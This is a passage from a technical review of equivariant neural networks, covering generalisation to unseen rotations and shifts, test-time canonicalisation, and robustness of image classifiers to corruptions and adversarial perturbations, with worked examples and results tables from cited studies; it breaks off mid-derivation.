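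These low scores do not mean that the models' features are invariant to rotation. Wang and colleagues trained linear probes on three of the open models to sort turns into small, medium and large. On a scale from 0 for guessing to 100 for perfect, the probes scored 17 to 19 points higher than the models' own answers, although both used the same final features. Asked for the exact angle, the three models answered 0, 90 or 180 degrees at least 91.8% of the time, and did much the same when given no images. In another experiment, a small added network read the approximate rotation from a model's frozen visual features and passed it back to the model as text. This raised average accuracy over eight rotation tasks by 7.9 to 12.6 points, so these models retained information about pose that they were not using.

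## Do equivariant models generalise to unseen transformations?

An ordinary network trained without upright fives has to rely on similar-looking training images when it is given one. An equivariant network satisfies f(gx) = ρ(g)f(x), so its output at one pose determines its output at every other. If the task has the same symmetry, the network is exactly as accurate at poses missing from the training set as at poses in it.

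### Why the error is the same at every pose

Let y(x) be the correct output for x. Suppose that it follows the same rule as the model, y(gx) = ρ(g)y(x), and that ρ(g) preserves lengths, as rotations, reflections and reorderings do. Then

‖f(gx) − y(gx)‖ = ‖ρ(g)f(x) − ρ(g)y(x)‖ = ‖ρ(g)(f(x) − y(x))‖ = ‖f(x) − y(x)‖.

The last step requires ρ(g) to preserve lengths. If ρ(g) doubled every length, as it might for an enlargement, the error would double too. The argument doesn't depend on the network's weights, so it holds throughout training.

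Suppose the task on the ring is to subtract each cell from its right-hand neighbour, so that (3,1,2,0) should give (−2,1,−2,3). An equivariant layer that has trained only briefly might compute the neighbour minus 0.9 times the cell. It would give (−1.7,1.1,−1.8,3), with a squared error of 0.09 + 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.14. For the shifted input (0,3,1,2), it would give (3,−1.7,1.1,−1.8) instead of (3,−2,1,−2), and the squared error would again be 0.14.

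With further training, this one example is enough for the layer to learn the whole task. The example gives four equations in the layer's four free weights, and these equations have a single solution because no Fourier coefficient of (3,1,2,0) is zero.

An unrestricted linear layer has 16 weights, and many settings fit the training example perfectly. Gradient descent from zero weights finds the setting that takes the dot product of a new input with the training input (3,1,2,0), divides it by 14, and multiplies the training target by the result. For (0,3,1,2) the dot product is 5, so the layer returns 5/14 of the training target, about (−0.7,0.4,−0.7,1.1). Its squared error is 31.7, compared with 18 for a layer that always returns zeros.

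### Uniform error is not small error

Wang (2026), in *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, tested the argument on small world models, which predict what will happen after an action. An encoder E turns a situation s into features, and a predictor F estimates the features of the next situation, s′, from s and the action a. The error measure is

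sum of ‖F(s,a) − E(s′)‖² / sum of ‖E(s′) − E(s)‖²,

which is 1 for a model that always predicts no change. Rotating every situation and action multiplies each difference by ρ(g), so neither sum changes.

Wang trained the models on a quarter of the circle of orientations in two tasks, a simulation of pushing a T-shaped block across a table and a task using three-dimensional point clouds. Wang then rotated the test cases and divided the worst error at unseen orientations by the error at familiar ones. For the equivariant models, this ratio was 1.00 in both tasks. For ordinary networks with 4.5 to 7.4 times as many parameters and no data augmentation, the median ratio over five runs was 12.7 for the block and 17.2 for the point clouds.

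The ratio of 1.00 follows from the theorem, so measuring it mainly checks that the code is correct, as Wang points out. The failure of the ordinary networks is more informative. In the block-pushing task, their predictions of the pusher's own movement remained usable at unseen orientations, with error rising from 0.002 to 0.09, but their error on the block's rotation rose from 0.77 to 2.33, which is much worse than predicting no change.

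The table shows errors on the point clouds for different amounts of training data, all from the familiar quarter of the circle.

| Training examples | Equivariant, any pose | Ordinary, familiar poses | Ordinary, random rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 2.03 |
| 128 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 1.66 |
| 512 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 3.15 |

On poses seen in training, the equivariant model had no advantage, and with 128 or more examples it was clearly worse. Its predictions were equally accurate in every pose but still mediocre, with an error of 0.43.

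An equivariant network can have higher error at familiar poses partly because its simple layers can't represent the task. In Wang's experiment, two objects exerted a torque on each other, which depends on a cross product of vectors. The equivariant network could combine vectors but not multiply them, and its error at familiar poses was 0.30, against 0.07 for an ordinary network. The ordinary network's error was 11.7 times larger at unseen rotations than at familiar poses. Adding a cross-product layer to the equivariant network closed about a quarter of the gap at familiar poses, and its error at unseen rotations stayed equal to its error at familiar ones (a ratio of 1.00).

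These tests favour equivariant networks in that most of the simulated worlds were built from the same kinds of operation as the networks. Real physics may not follow those operations. One test used recordings from a real robot arm, which mostly pointed downwards. The two kinds of model had similar errors at the recorded orientations (0.003 and 0.004), but over random rotations the ordinary network's error was 11.4 times larger. The rotated cases were computed from the recordings by assuming the symmetry, so this test does not check whether the symmetry holds on a real arm.

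The group must also match the symmetries of the problem. In the block-pushing simulator, every rotation gives an equivalent problem as long as the block stays clear of the walls. When the block touches a wall of the square arena, only quarter-turns do so. Similarly, if two objects interact, rotating the whole scene gives an equivalent problem, but rotating one object alone does not.

### Augmentation and planning

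In a separate, simpler test by Wang, ordinary networks without augmentation had ratios of 67 in two dimensions and 951 in three. Augmenting with all rotations reduced these to 1.06 and 1.46. Augmenting over only a narrow range of angles gave ratios of 119 and 38, so the gain came from covering the poses in the test.

A world model is usually part of a system that plans actions, and the guarantee covers the system's behaviour only if the planner is equivariant too. Wang tested an equivariant world model and an ordinary one, both with an equivariant planner, on 48 block-turning tasks. Each task was run in a familiar orientation and in unseen ones. The final error in the block's angle was the same in familiar and unseen orientations with the equivariant model, but 3.7 degrees larger in the unseen ones with the ordinary model.

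A second planner limited actions to a square range, which is symmetric only under quarter-turns. With this planner, the equivariant model's results on individual tasks changed by up to 34 degrees between orientations, although the average change was close to zero.

In a three-dimensional version, the ratio of errors in the final orientation was 1.000 for the equivariant model, 1.40 for the ordinary model and 1.07 for the ordinary model with full augmentation. The last ratio is close to 1, but its 95% confidence interval, 1.008 to 1.119, excludes 1.

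### Learning the transformation rule from a limited range

Dinh and Deny gave a network examples of small transformations and let it learn a matrix that represents one step. Applying the matrix repeatedly produces larger transformations. On the ring, for example, a network that has learned the shift by one can handle a shift by three by applying the matrix three times.

Their images were blue MNIST digits, excluding nines, on random checkerboard backgrounds. The digits were either rotated in steps of 36 degrees, giving ten poses, or shifted in steps of two pixels with wraparound at the edges, giving 14 positions along each axis. The training images were rotated or shifted by at most two steps in either direction.

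A single linear layer f turns the image into 70 features, and a 70-by-70 matrix φ, the latent operator, stands for one step. For each digit, the program makes two views, x₁ and x₂, transformed by k₁ and k₂ steps. The network undoes both transformations in its features:

Z₁ = φ^(−k₁) f(x₁) and Z₂ = φ^(−k₂) f(x₂).

The loss is a classification loss on Z₁ plus ‖Z₁ − Z₂‖², which penalises differences between Z₁ and Z₂. Training requires the values of k₁ and k₂.

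In one version, φ is fixed in advance and cycles the features, as a shift does on the ring. In the other, φ starts as a random length-preserving matrix, and the loss includes a third term, ‖φ⁷⁰ − I‖, which pushes φ towards returning the features to their starting point after 70 steps. Dinh and Deny chose 70 because it is the number of features, and note that they did not have to match it to the true period. But 70 is a multiple of both true periods, 10 and 14, so the penalty happened to agree with the data. With a period of nine it would have conflicted with the data, since φ⁹ and φ⁷⁰ can both be the identity only if φ is.

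The pose of a test image is unknown, so the method has to estimate it:

1. Encode 2,000 validation images whose poses are known, and use φ to bring their features to the standard pose. These serve as references.
2. Encode the test image and undo each possible number of steps in turn.
3. Keep the version that lies closest to any reference, and classify it.

The table gives accuracy (%) for digits in their original pose and under large transformations absent from training. The ordinary network has the same layers but no operator.

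| Test digits | Ordinary network | Fixed operator | Learned operator | Learned operator, pose given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not rotated | 77.3 | 86.8 | 85.4 | 96.1 |
| Rotated by 180 degrees | 25.6 | 86.6 | 86.7 | 95.7 |
| Not shifted vertically | 83.3 | 94.1 | 91.9 | 96.0 |
| Shifted vertically by 10 pixels | 13.6 | 93.6 | 92.1 | 95.1 |
| Not shifted horizontally | 89.5 | 94.1 | 92.2 | 95.6 |
| Shifted horizontally by 14 pixels | 28.3 | 89.6 | 71.7 | 83.7 |

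For rotations and vertical shifts, accuracy hardly depended on whether the transformation had appeared in training. One likely reason is that the encoder is linear. If a linear encoder is equivariant on some images, it is equivariant on every weighted sum of them, which may include images in new poses.

The learned operator performed worse on large horizontal shifts, even when the pose was given. A shift of 14 pixels takes seven steps, so small errors in φ probably accumulate. Estimating the pose also lowered accuracy by about ten points on rotated digits. The nearest-reference search found the correct rotation only 72% of the time with 2,000 references, and 54% with 100.

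To handle unseen combinations of shifts, Dinh and Deny stacked two encoders, each with its own operator. They trained on digits shifted horizontally or vertically, never both, and tested on digits shifted in both directions. The ordinary network's accuracy fell rapidly outside the training positions, while models with either kind of operator stayed accurate on most new combinations. This test was easier than the one in the table because they gave the model the distance each digit had moved. The approach could greatly reduce the training data needed, since 14 shifts in each of two directions make 196 combinations but only 28 single shifts.

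Dinh and Deny list several obstacles to using the method on realistic images. There is no theory of how far beyond the training range an operator stays equivariant. Nobody knows which layer of a deep network should hold the operator, or what mathematical form it should take. One linear layer is enough for shifts and rotations in the image plane, but the number needed for rotations in depth is unknown.

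### When the symmetry holds only approximately

The constant-error result weakens gradually as equivariance becomes approximate. Let ε be the mismatch ‖f(gx) − ρ(g)f(x)‖ for an input x and a transformation g. If the task is still exactly symmetric and ρ(g) still preserves lengths, then

‖f(gx) − y(gx)‖ ≤ ‖f(gx) − ρ(g)f(x)‖ + ‖ρ(g)f(x) − ρ(g)y(x)‖ = ε + ‖f(x) − y(x)‖.

The error at the new pose can exceed the error at the old one by at most ε. A small mismatch therefore adds little error, but a large one removes the guarantee, although the model may still perform well.

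*EquiVLA* is a useful case because only four of its eight rotations, the quarter-turns, are exact. It adapts GR00T N1.5, Nvidia's robot model, which takes camera images and a spoken or written instruction and outputs movements. The system keeps the image part of the model frozen and runs it on the camera image in eight rotations. It then moves each patch's features back to the matching position, or to the nearest one at the angles between quarter-turns, and averages the results. A new equivariant network turns the averaged features into movements.

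The researchers measured the mismatch as the distance between the movement for a rotated scene and the rotated movement for the original scene, averaged over 500 observations and all eight rotations. The mismatch was 7.75 for the original model, 0.84 with only the new movement network and 0.28 for the full system. With only the new movement network, it was higher at angles between quarter-turns than at quarter-turns.

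The next table shows success on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, for different numbers of built-in rotations.

| Rotations | Success (%) | Time per step (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| None (GR00T N1.5) | 78.1 | 64 |
| 4 | 91.6 | 161 |
| 8 | 92.6 | 194 |
| 16 | 94.3 | 243 |

The policy succeeded slightly less often with four rotations that fit the grid exactly than with eight or 16, although most of the 16 are only approximate. These averages show that approximate angles do little harm, but they don't show how well the policy extrapolates, because they don't separate familiar orientations from unfamiliar ones.

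The real-robot results have the same limitation, since the objects' orientations probably also varied in the 150 demonstrations for each task. But they suggest that equivariance helps most when orientation varies. The equivariant policy aligned a letter block lying at a random angle in 19 of 20 trials, compared with 13 for GR00T N1.5, and stacked a triangular block in 10, compared with 3. On folding shorts that always lay at nearly the same angle, both succeeded 17 times.

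A much looser form of equivariance can also help on held-out rotations. In *Generator-Aligned Representation Interfaces for Diagnostic Soft Equivariance*, Li and Cheng (2026) run an ordinary sequence network on an input and a few transformed copies of it. The model aligns the copies' features in a common frame, lets them exchange information and combines them. On ImageNet, with quarter-turns as the built-in transformations, accuracy on held-out rotations was 1.34 points higher than a matched baseline's. The normalised mismatch between transformed features and features of the transformed image fell only from 0.983 to 0.831, where zero would be exact equivariance. With a mismatch that large, the inequality above guarantees almost nothing, so the evidence for the method is the accuracy results.

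Their test on ModelNet40, a set of 3D objects, comes closer to testing extrapolation. The model received copies rotated only about the x and y axes and was tested on objects rotated about the z axis. Using quarter-turns instead of half-turns for the copies raised accuracy on this test by 8.97 points and changed accuracy on unrotated objects by only 0.33 points. Adding copies rotated about z raised accuracy by only another 0.51 points.

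Group theory provides a possible explanation. A quarter-turn about z equals a quarter-turn about x, one about y and a reversed one about x, combined in a suitable order. The only new rotation that half-turns about x and y can produce is a half-turn about z. The quarter-turns therefore gave the model what it needed to construct the missing rotations. However, the model did not have to obey the group's rules exactly, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

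### New objects in familiar poses

Generalisation can also mean recognising a new object after learning, from other objects, how poses work. In *Infinite dSprites for Disentangled Continual Learning*, Dziadzio, Yıldız and colleagues (2023) wrote a program that generates an unlimited supply of flat, irregular shapes. Half of each shape is black, so that its orientation is unambiguous. They trained networks on 500 tasks in sequence, each with ten new shapes in 625 combinations of size, orientation and position. Learning new tasks usually makes a network forget old ones, so after each task they tested the network on all the shapes so far.

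Their equivariant method trains a network to estimate the transformation that returns an image to its standard form. It applies this transformation and compares the result with one stored picture of each shape. The invariant method uses a contrastive loss that treats an image and the stored picture of its shape as a matching pair. It classifies a new image by finding the nearest stored picture in feature space.

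The invariant method's accuracy declined as shapes accumulated, though it was still well above chance after a thousand of them. The equivariant method kept its accuracy. Dziadzio and colleagues suggest that the equivariant method did so because estimating size, angle and position is the same task for every shape, so learning about one shape helps with the next. An invariant network has to separate a growing number of shapes with the same weights.

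The equivariant method also worked on shapes it had not been trained on. After 200 tasks, Dziadzio and colleagues stored one picture of each new shape and tested the network without further training.

| Stored pictures | 10 new shapes (%) | 100 new shapes (%) | 1,000 new shapes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New shapes only | 100 | 98 | 95 |
| New shapes and the 2,000 old ones | 96 | 95 | 93 |

Dziadzio and colleagues did not test the invariant method on new shapes, so their direct comparison covers only shapes that both methods had trained on. That comparison favours the equivariant network, which learned from the true size, angle and position of every training image and was designed for the right family of transformations. The invariant method had neither advantage, and might have done better with more than one stored picture per shape. As they acknowledge, photographs come with no such labels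 and no obvious standard form.

### Finding a familiar pose at test time

A model can also avoid unseen poses by turning each input into a familiar pose. The earlier rule for the ring, "largest value first", gives every orbit a standard form but ignores which forms appeared in training. *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (Singhal, Feng and colleagues, 2025) instead uses large pretrained models to choose the most typical form. Its method, FoCal, needs no retraining. It generates transformed versions of an image, gives each a score called an energy, and passes the version with the lowest energy to an existing model.

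The energy has two parts. The first uses CLIP, which scores how well an image matches each of many category names. This part is low when the best match is strong. The second adds noise to the image and measures how badly the image generator Stable Diffusion predicts that noise, which should be easier for typical images. For eight rotations, the program tries every version. For continuous changes, such as colour shifts, it searches more selectively and usually finds a good version in 50 to 100 evaluations.

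This procedure gives exact invariance for any energy, even a crude one. If the transformations form a group, x and gx have the same orbit, so the search compares the same versions and picks the same one, unless two versions tie for the minimum. The constant-error result then applies to the whole system, so the error at every pose equals the existing model's error on the chosen version.

Singhal and colleagues stress that an invariant answer can still be wrong. For accuracy, at least one version of the image must be typical, the energy function must rank that version above the untypical ones, and the existing model must work best on typical images. Where these conditions hold, the method can help with changes that no equivariant layer covers, such as lighting or viewpoint. A photograph doesn't show the back of an object, so a change of viewpoint is not invertible. A generative model therefore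 has to fill in the unseen parts of the new view, and invariance is only approximate.

Singhal and colleagues report that their method, FoCal, gave 50% higher accuracy than a version of CLIP without it on difficult viewpoints of rendered 3D objects. On flat rotations, FoCal matched or beat a canonicaliser trained specifically for them.

Wang compared simpler methods of this kind with a built-in symmetry. Rotating each point cloud to line up with its principal axes, the directions in which it is most spread out, kept the ratio at 1.00 and needed only one run of the model. This alignment becomes unreliable when the spread along two axes is nearly equal, because the chosen pose can then jump, as it can with any single choice of standard pose. Averaging an ordinary network's outputs over 60 rotations brought the ratio to 1.16 and took about 85 times as long.

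Choosing the single best version can also go wrong because the energy comes from a neural network and has many false minima. In *Inverting Data Transformations via Diffusion Sampling*, Kim, Kaba and colleagues (2026) instead draw a transformation at random, favouring those that make the input look typical. They prove that when the input is transformed, these probabilities shift to match, so predictions are equivariant on average for any energy function. The energy only has to rank versions of the same input correctly, which is much easier than judging how typical an image is among all images. Their sampler starts from a smoothed energy without the false minima and gradually restores the detail. On images with distorted perspective and on differential equations, it improved pretrained networks more than the canonicalisation methods they compared it with.

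## Which representation is more robust to corruption and attack?

Equivariance controls how a model responds to the transformations in its group, but many of the changes that cause errors in practice don't belong to any group. Fog hides part of a scene, a cheap sensor adds noise, and an attacker may alter an input to make the model fail (an adversarial example).

### Two opposite errors

A model makes a sensitivity error when its answer changes even though nothing relevant in the input has changed. It makes an invariance error when it keeps its answer even though the correct answer has changed. If the task is to recognise a ring however it is shifted, a classifier that gives each cell a different weight makes sensitivity errors, because its score changes with the shift. A classifier that uses only the largest value makes invariance errors, because different rings can share that value.

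A network with no built-in symmetry can still be far too invariant, if "invariance" means that its output stays the same under any kind of change to the input. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated this with an invertible image classifier, whose final features can be used to reconstruct the picture exactly. The classifier uses 1,000 of these features as its scores for ImageNet's classes and ignores the rest. Its error rate on ImageNet was 29.5%, similar to the 30.4% of ResNet-18, a standard network. For almost any picture, the researchers could change the visible object completely while all 1,000 scores stayed the same. The ignored features largely determined what people saw. An ordinary network, ResNet-152, had the same weakness.

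Jacobsen and colleagues trace the problem to the usual classification loss, cross-entropy, which rewards a network for giving the correct label a high probability. If a few features are enough to do that on the training data, nothing rewards the network for using the others. With y for the label, s for the class scores and n for the ignored features, the information that the picture contains about the label is

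I(y; s, n) = I(y; s) + I(y; n | s).

Training directly raises only the first term. The ignored features may still duplicate some of the label information in the scores, and that copy is useful when an unfamiliar input makes the scores unreliable. The researchers therefore added a second classifier that tries to predict the label from the ignored features, and trained the main network to make this classifier fail. They prove that the scores then contain all the label information, under certain assumptions about how the unfamiliar inputs differ from the training data.

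Sanborn and Miolane's triple-correlation layer removed a similar failure from small networks, because it gives two inputs the same features only when one is a transformed copy of the other. But even a complete invariant like this can't prevent invariance errors in the final answer, because the classifier that follows can still ignore most of the features.

### How training against one error causes the other

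The standard defence against sensitivity errors is adversarial training, which trains the network on altered inputs that keep their original labels. The designer sets a maximum size for the alterations and assumes that no alteration within this limit changes the correct answer.

Suppose the correct class of a two-pixel image depends only on whether the first pixel is brighter than 0.5. For the image (0.7, 0.2), lowering the first pixel by 0.3 changes the class, but no change to the second pixel does. A model trained to keep its answer constant when each pixel changes by up to 0.1 may still react to a change of 0.5 in the second pixel. If the limit is raised to 0.3, the model is also trained to keep its answer when the first pixel falls to 0.4, which is wrong. No single limit prevents both errors, because the size of a change doesn't measure its relevance.

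Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, using MNIST digits, whose pixels range from 0 to 1. They altered digits, automatically or by hand, so that people would read them as different digits, and asked 40 people to label the results. The table shows how often several models agreed with people on the automatically altered digits that people labelled differently from the originals.

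| Model | Unaltered digits (%) | Changes of up to 0.3 (%) | Changes of up to 0.4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 99 | 33 | 51 |
| Adversarial training, limit 0.3 | 99 | 0 | 16 |
| Binary-ABS, another defence | 99 | 0 | 8 |

The scores are higher for larger changes because they are more likely to alter a model's answer. The defended models did worse than the undefended one at both sizes. Training with larger limits made the models more vulnerable to invariance errors, and even limits below 0.1 had some effect.

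One model has a mathematical guarantee that it classifies at least 87% of test digits correctly under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. Its labels matched people's on 60% of the automatically made examples (63% in the paper's results section) and on 12% of the 50 made by hand, close to the 10% expected from guessing. The proof is correct, but it defines the right answer as the original label, even when people no longer agree with that label. The model still gave the original label for 96% of the automatically made examples.

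Tramèr and colleagues explain why such a model can still score well on ordinary test digits. MNIST's digits are centred and tidy, so no training image lies close to one from another class. Simple cues also predict the class better than they should. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good predictor of an 8, and small changes to the image hardly affect it, but it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8. Adding small rotations and shifts during training made the defended models agree with people more often, though those trained with large limits still did worse than an undefended model.

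The experiment covers only MNIST, the one image dataset on which models of the time could resist changes of this size, but the underlying problem is more general. Replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple in an ImageNet photograph can change it by the same amount as noise that nobody notices. However, Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which adversarially trained models rarely gave two pictures of different classes nearly the same scores. Jacobsen and colleagues had found such pairs easy to produce with ordinary models. Adversarial training can therefore make a model's decisions too invariant within a small region around each image while making its scores more informative overall.

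### The cost of shift invariance

Built-in symmetry can also make a model more sensitive. *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge and colleagues, 2021) studies a problem with one image per class. Both images are 0 except at one shared pixel, which is 1 in one image and −1 in the other. On the ring, these are (1,0,0,0) and (−1,0,0,0).

An ordinary linear classifier can use the first cell alone, and an attacker then has to reduce that cell from 1 to 0, a change of length 1. A shift-invariant linear classifier can use only the sum of the cells. Subtracting 0.25 from every cell brings the sum to zero, a change of length √(4 × 0.25²) = 0.5. With d pixels the length is 1/√d. For a 28 by 28 image, that is 1/28, or about 0.036, so a change far too faint to see is enough.

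Nonlinear invariants need not be so fragile. The sum of the cubes of the cells is also shift-invariant and separates the two classes. The smallest change that brings it to zero reduces the 1 to 0.5 and sets one other cell to −0.5. This change has length 0.71 however many pixels there are. No shift-invariant classifier can do better on both classes, because (1,0,0,0) is 1.41 away from (0,−1,0,0), which must belong to the other class. Invariance therefore reduces the distance by 29% in this example, and the rest of the loss comes from adding up the cells.

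Real networks can nevertheless learn the fragile solution. Singla and colleagues prove that an infinitely wide two-layer convolutional network that ends by averaging over all positions separates these two images by their sums. In their experiments, trained convolutional networks also became less robust as the images grew, at about the predicted rate.

On MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, fully connected networks were more robust than shift-invariant convolutional ones, and making a convolutional network less shift-invariant made it more robust. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, networks with more shift invariance (ResNet and VGG) were less robust than networks with less (AlexNet, Transformers and fully connected networks). That comparison is weaker evidence because these networks differ in many other ways.

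Singla and colleagues cite a similar result for rotation, in which augmentation with more rotations lowered the adversarial robustness of both ordinary and group-equivariant convolutional networks. *Can we have it all?* (Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues, 2021) proves a trade-off between robustness to spatial transformations and robustness to small pixel changes in a simple statistical setting. In the paper's experiments, the larger the pixel changes used in adversarial training, the less robust the networks became to spatial transformations. Gradually increasing the difficulty of both the pixel changes and the spatial transformations during training improved robustness to both.

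### Attacks that use the built-in transformations

An exactly invariant model gives the same answer for gx as for x, so an attacker cannot change its answer by applying a transformation from the group. *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo, 2018) found that rotation-equivariant networks were significantly less vulnerable than ordinary networks to geometric attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

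This protection depends on keeping the symmetry exact. *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation* (2026) studies networks given extra inputs that mark position, which break the symmetry and can make training easier. On ImageNet, a shift-invariant classifier that kept these inputs at test time was substantially more vulnerable to adversarial shifts that wrap round the image edges. Using the inputs only in training restored the consistency of the strictly invariant design.

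Robustness to small pixel changes does not ensure robustness to spatial attacks. *Understanding (Non-)Robust Feature Disentanglement* (2020) found that classifiers trained on images that kept only features robust to small pixel changes were worse at resisting spatial attacks than classifiers trained on ordinary images, even when their architecture was designed for spatial transformations.

### Noise, blur and weather

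For corruptions that nobody has chosen to cause errors, the best direct comparison is Bhardwaj, McClinton and colleagues (2023), in *Steerable Equivariant Representation Learning*. They trained two ResNet-50 networks to classify ImageNet photographs with the same augmentations. The baseline used the ordinary classification loss, which encourages invariance to the augmentations. The other network had an additional term for crops and one for colour changes,

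‖M(e(x), θ) − e(g(x))‖²,

where e gives the features, θ describes the change g, and M is a small learned network that predicts the new features. A further term pushed the features of different images apart, which keeps the copies of one image from collapsing onto one point.

M's prediction error, as a fraction of how far the features moved, was 0.47 for crops and 0.66 for colour changes, compared with 0.98 for both in the baseline. The equivariance was therefore only approximate, but much better than the baseline's.

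On ImageNet-C, the equivariant network had a mean corruption error of 0.81, compared with 0.845 for the baseline (lower is better). It was more accurate on all 15 corruptions, by 2.3 points on average. On unaltered images it was slightly less accurate, at 74.96% against 75.17%. M adds only about 1% more parameters than the baseline has.

The gains were largest for three kinds of noise, at 3.4 to 3.6 points, although the equivariance terms covered only crops and colours. For brightness and contrast, the corruptions most like the colour changes, the gains were only 1.6 and 1.7 points, so a learned rule for colour is unlikely to be the main reason for the improvement. The term that pushes images apart may have contributed, as may the two extra views of each image that the equivariant network received in training. Soft Equivariance Regularization, which applies its loss at an early layer, raised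 accuracy on the same benchmark by 1.1 points.

The learned maps can also help detect corrupted inputs. The features of altered copies of an image vary more when the image is unlike the training data. Instead of processing every copy, the network can process the image once and use M to compute the copies' features, which Bhardwaj and colleagues found to be nearly 50 times faster. This detected corrupted images better than the same procedure with the invariant network.

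### Equivariant layers without adversarial training

Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness*, make a stronger claim: that equivariant layers protect against small adversarial pixel changes without any training on such changes. (This is a different group from the other Wangs above.) Part of their argument concerns the Jacobian J(x), the matrix that says how fast each output changes with each pixel. Differentiating f(gx) = ρ(g)f(x) gives

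J(gx) = ρ(g) J(x) g⁻¹,

where g now stands for the matrix that transforms the input. If both matrices preserve lengths, J has the same size at every pose.

The size can be equal and still large, however. On the ring, taking differences between neighbours is equivariant, and so is taking those differences and multiplying them by 100, which is 100 times as sensitive. The researchers also argue that equivariance smooths the response to changes along an orbit, but accept that changes in other directions can have large effects. Under quarter-turns, an orbit is at most four separate images, so a tiny pixel change almost never leads from one to another. The theory therefore gives little reason to expect protection, and the case for it rests on the experiments.

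In one of these, the researchers replaced the first layer of an ordinary network with three parallel branches: one ordinary, one equivariant to quarter-turns and one equivariant to changes of scale. They tested the networks with two standard gradient-based attacks. Under the stronger attack, with changes of up to 0.01 per pixel, the ordinary network classified 2.5% of CIFAR-100 images correctly. Adding the rotation branch raised this to 24.7%, and adding both branches raised it to 29.6%. With changes of up to 0.04, the accuracy of the network with both branches fell to 6.0%.

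A ten-layer network with quarter-turn equivariance throughout came close to adversarial training on CIFAR-10:

| Largest change per pixel | Ordinary network, adversarial training (%) | Equivariant network, no adversarial training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 67.0 | 65.0 |
| 0.03 | 54.0 | 52.4 |
| 0.05 | 42.1 | 37.8 |

These gains are surprisingly large for networks trained without adversarial examples, so the results need stronger tests. A network can resist gradient-based attacks because its gradients are uninformative, and Wang and colleagues tried no gradient-free attacks. They also note that they used only small datasets and did not measure the extra computation of the equivariant layers. The branched networks do more computation in their first layer than the ordinary network.

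The gains were also inconsistent. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images with adversarial changes of up to 0.01, average accuracy was 7.3% for the ordinary network, 13.6% for the one with a rotation branch, and 3.0% for the one with both branches, which had been the most robust on clean images. The results conflict with those of Kamath and Singla, who found that more symmetry meant less adversarial robustness, and neither side has tested the other's networks under a common set of attacks.

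### Restoring equivariance at test time

*Robust Perception through Equivariance* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses equivariance to repair a network's input without changing the network. An ordinary network trained on photographs is roughly equivariant to flips, changes of size and small rotations. The paper measures this by transforming an image, computing its features, undoing the transformation in the features, and comparing the result with the features of the original image. On Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, the average similarity was 0.69 for unaltered images and 0.45 for attacked ones. Before making a prediction, the defence searches for a small change to the image that raises the similarity over eight transformations. After this step the similarity was 0.71.

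For comparison, they ran the same procedure with invariance, which compares the features averaged over all positions and so gives one constraint per transformation. Equivariance compares the features at each position separately, so a 100 by 100 feature map gives 10,000 constraints per transformation.

The table shows accuracy for ImageNet and, for the other two datasets, an overlap score for labelling every pixel. Only the ImageNet model had adversarial training. "Adapted" attacks take the defence into account.

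| Test images | No defence | Invariance restored | Equivariance restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, unaltered | 51.5 | 48.8 | 49.3 |
| ImageNet, standard attack | 26.5 | 28.6 | 32.2 |
| ImageNet, adapted attack | 26.5 | 28.9 | 30.4 |
| Cityscapes, unaltered | 58.3 | 33.8 | 38.0 |
| Cityscapes, standard attack | 1.3 | 14.5 | 30.8 |
| Cityscapes, adapted attack | 1.3 | 6.8 | 11.6 |
| PASCAL VOC, unaltered | 69.5 | 63.6 | 56.6 |
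| PASCAL VOC, standard attack | 6.5 | 39.1 | 43.5 |
| PASCAL VOC, adapted attack | 6.5 | 15.2 | 25.7 |

Equivariance did better than invariance under every attack in the table, and both used the same network and transformations. On a Cityscapes model with adversarial training, an adapted attack lowered the invariance defence's score to 23.3, below the 26.6 with no defence, while the equivariance defence scored 29.8.

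The adapted attacks also removed much of the apparent gain, which fell from 29.5 points to 10.3 on Cityscapes without adversarial training. The adapted attack relies on an approximation that Mao and colleagues acknowledge may be inaccurate, so an attack with a better approximation might reduce the gain further. The ImageNet figures come from a random 2% of the images.

The defence worked only for transformations that the network already handled. With a single type of transformation, it scored 26.0 on Cityscapes using resizing, 20.5 using flips and 17.0 using 15-degree rotations. It scored only 8.6 using 90-degree rotations, because the network was not equivariant to them even on unaltered images.

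The repair lowers accuracy on unaltered images and takes far more computation. Processing one image took 1.65 seconds with the repair and 0.016 without it. A tighter limit on the repair reduces both the loss of accuracy and the benefit. With the adversarially trained Cityscapes model, the tightest limit did not lower accuracy on unaltered images and added 0.4 points under attack, while the loosest lowered it by 4.5 points and added 3.2 under attack. Mao and colleagues suggest first checking each image for signs of an attack, which takes about a tenth of the time, and repairing only the suspicious ones.

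## When does building in a symmetry reduce error?

An equivariant model whose symmetry matches the task makes the same error at every pose, but an ordinary model may still have a lower average error. A built-in symmetry stops a model from fitting some of the noise in its training data. If the task has the symmetry only approximately, the constraint also stops the model from learning part of the correct function.

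### Splitting a predictor in two

Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, take any predictor f and average its outputs over the group:

f̄(x) = average over g of f(gx).

This average is invariant. (For an equivariant target, one averages ρ(g)⁻¹f(gx) instead.) The remainder r = f − f̄ averages to zero on every orbit. For example, if f returns the first cell of the ring, it takes the values 3, 0, 2 and 1 on the orbit of (3,1,2,0), so f̄ is 1.5 throughout and r is 1.5, −1.5, 0.5 and −0.5.

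Suppose that the correct answer t is invariant and that all versions of an input are equally likely. Then

mean of (f − t)² = mean of (f̄ − t)² + 2 · mean of (f̄ − t)r + mean of r².

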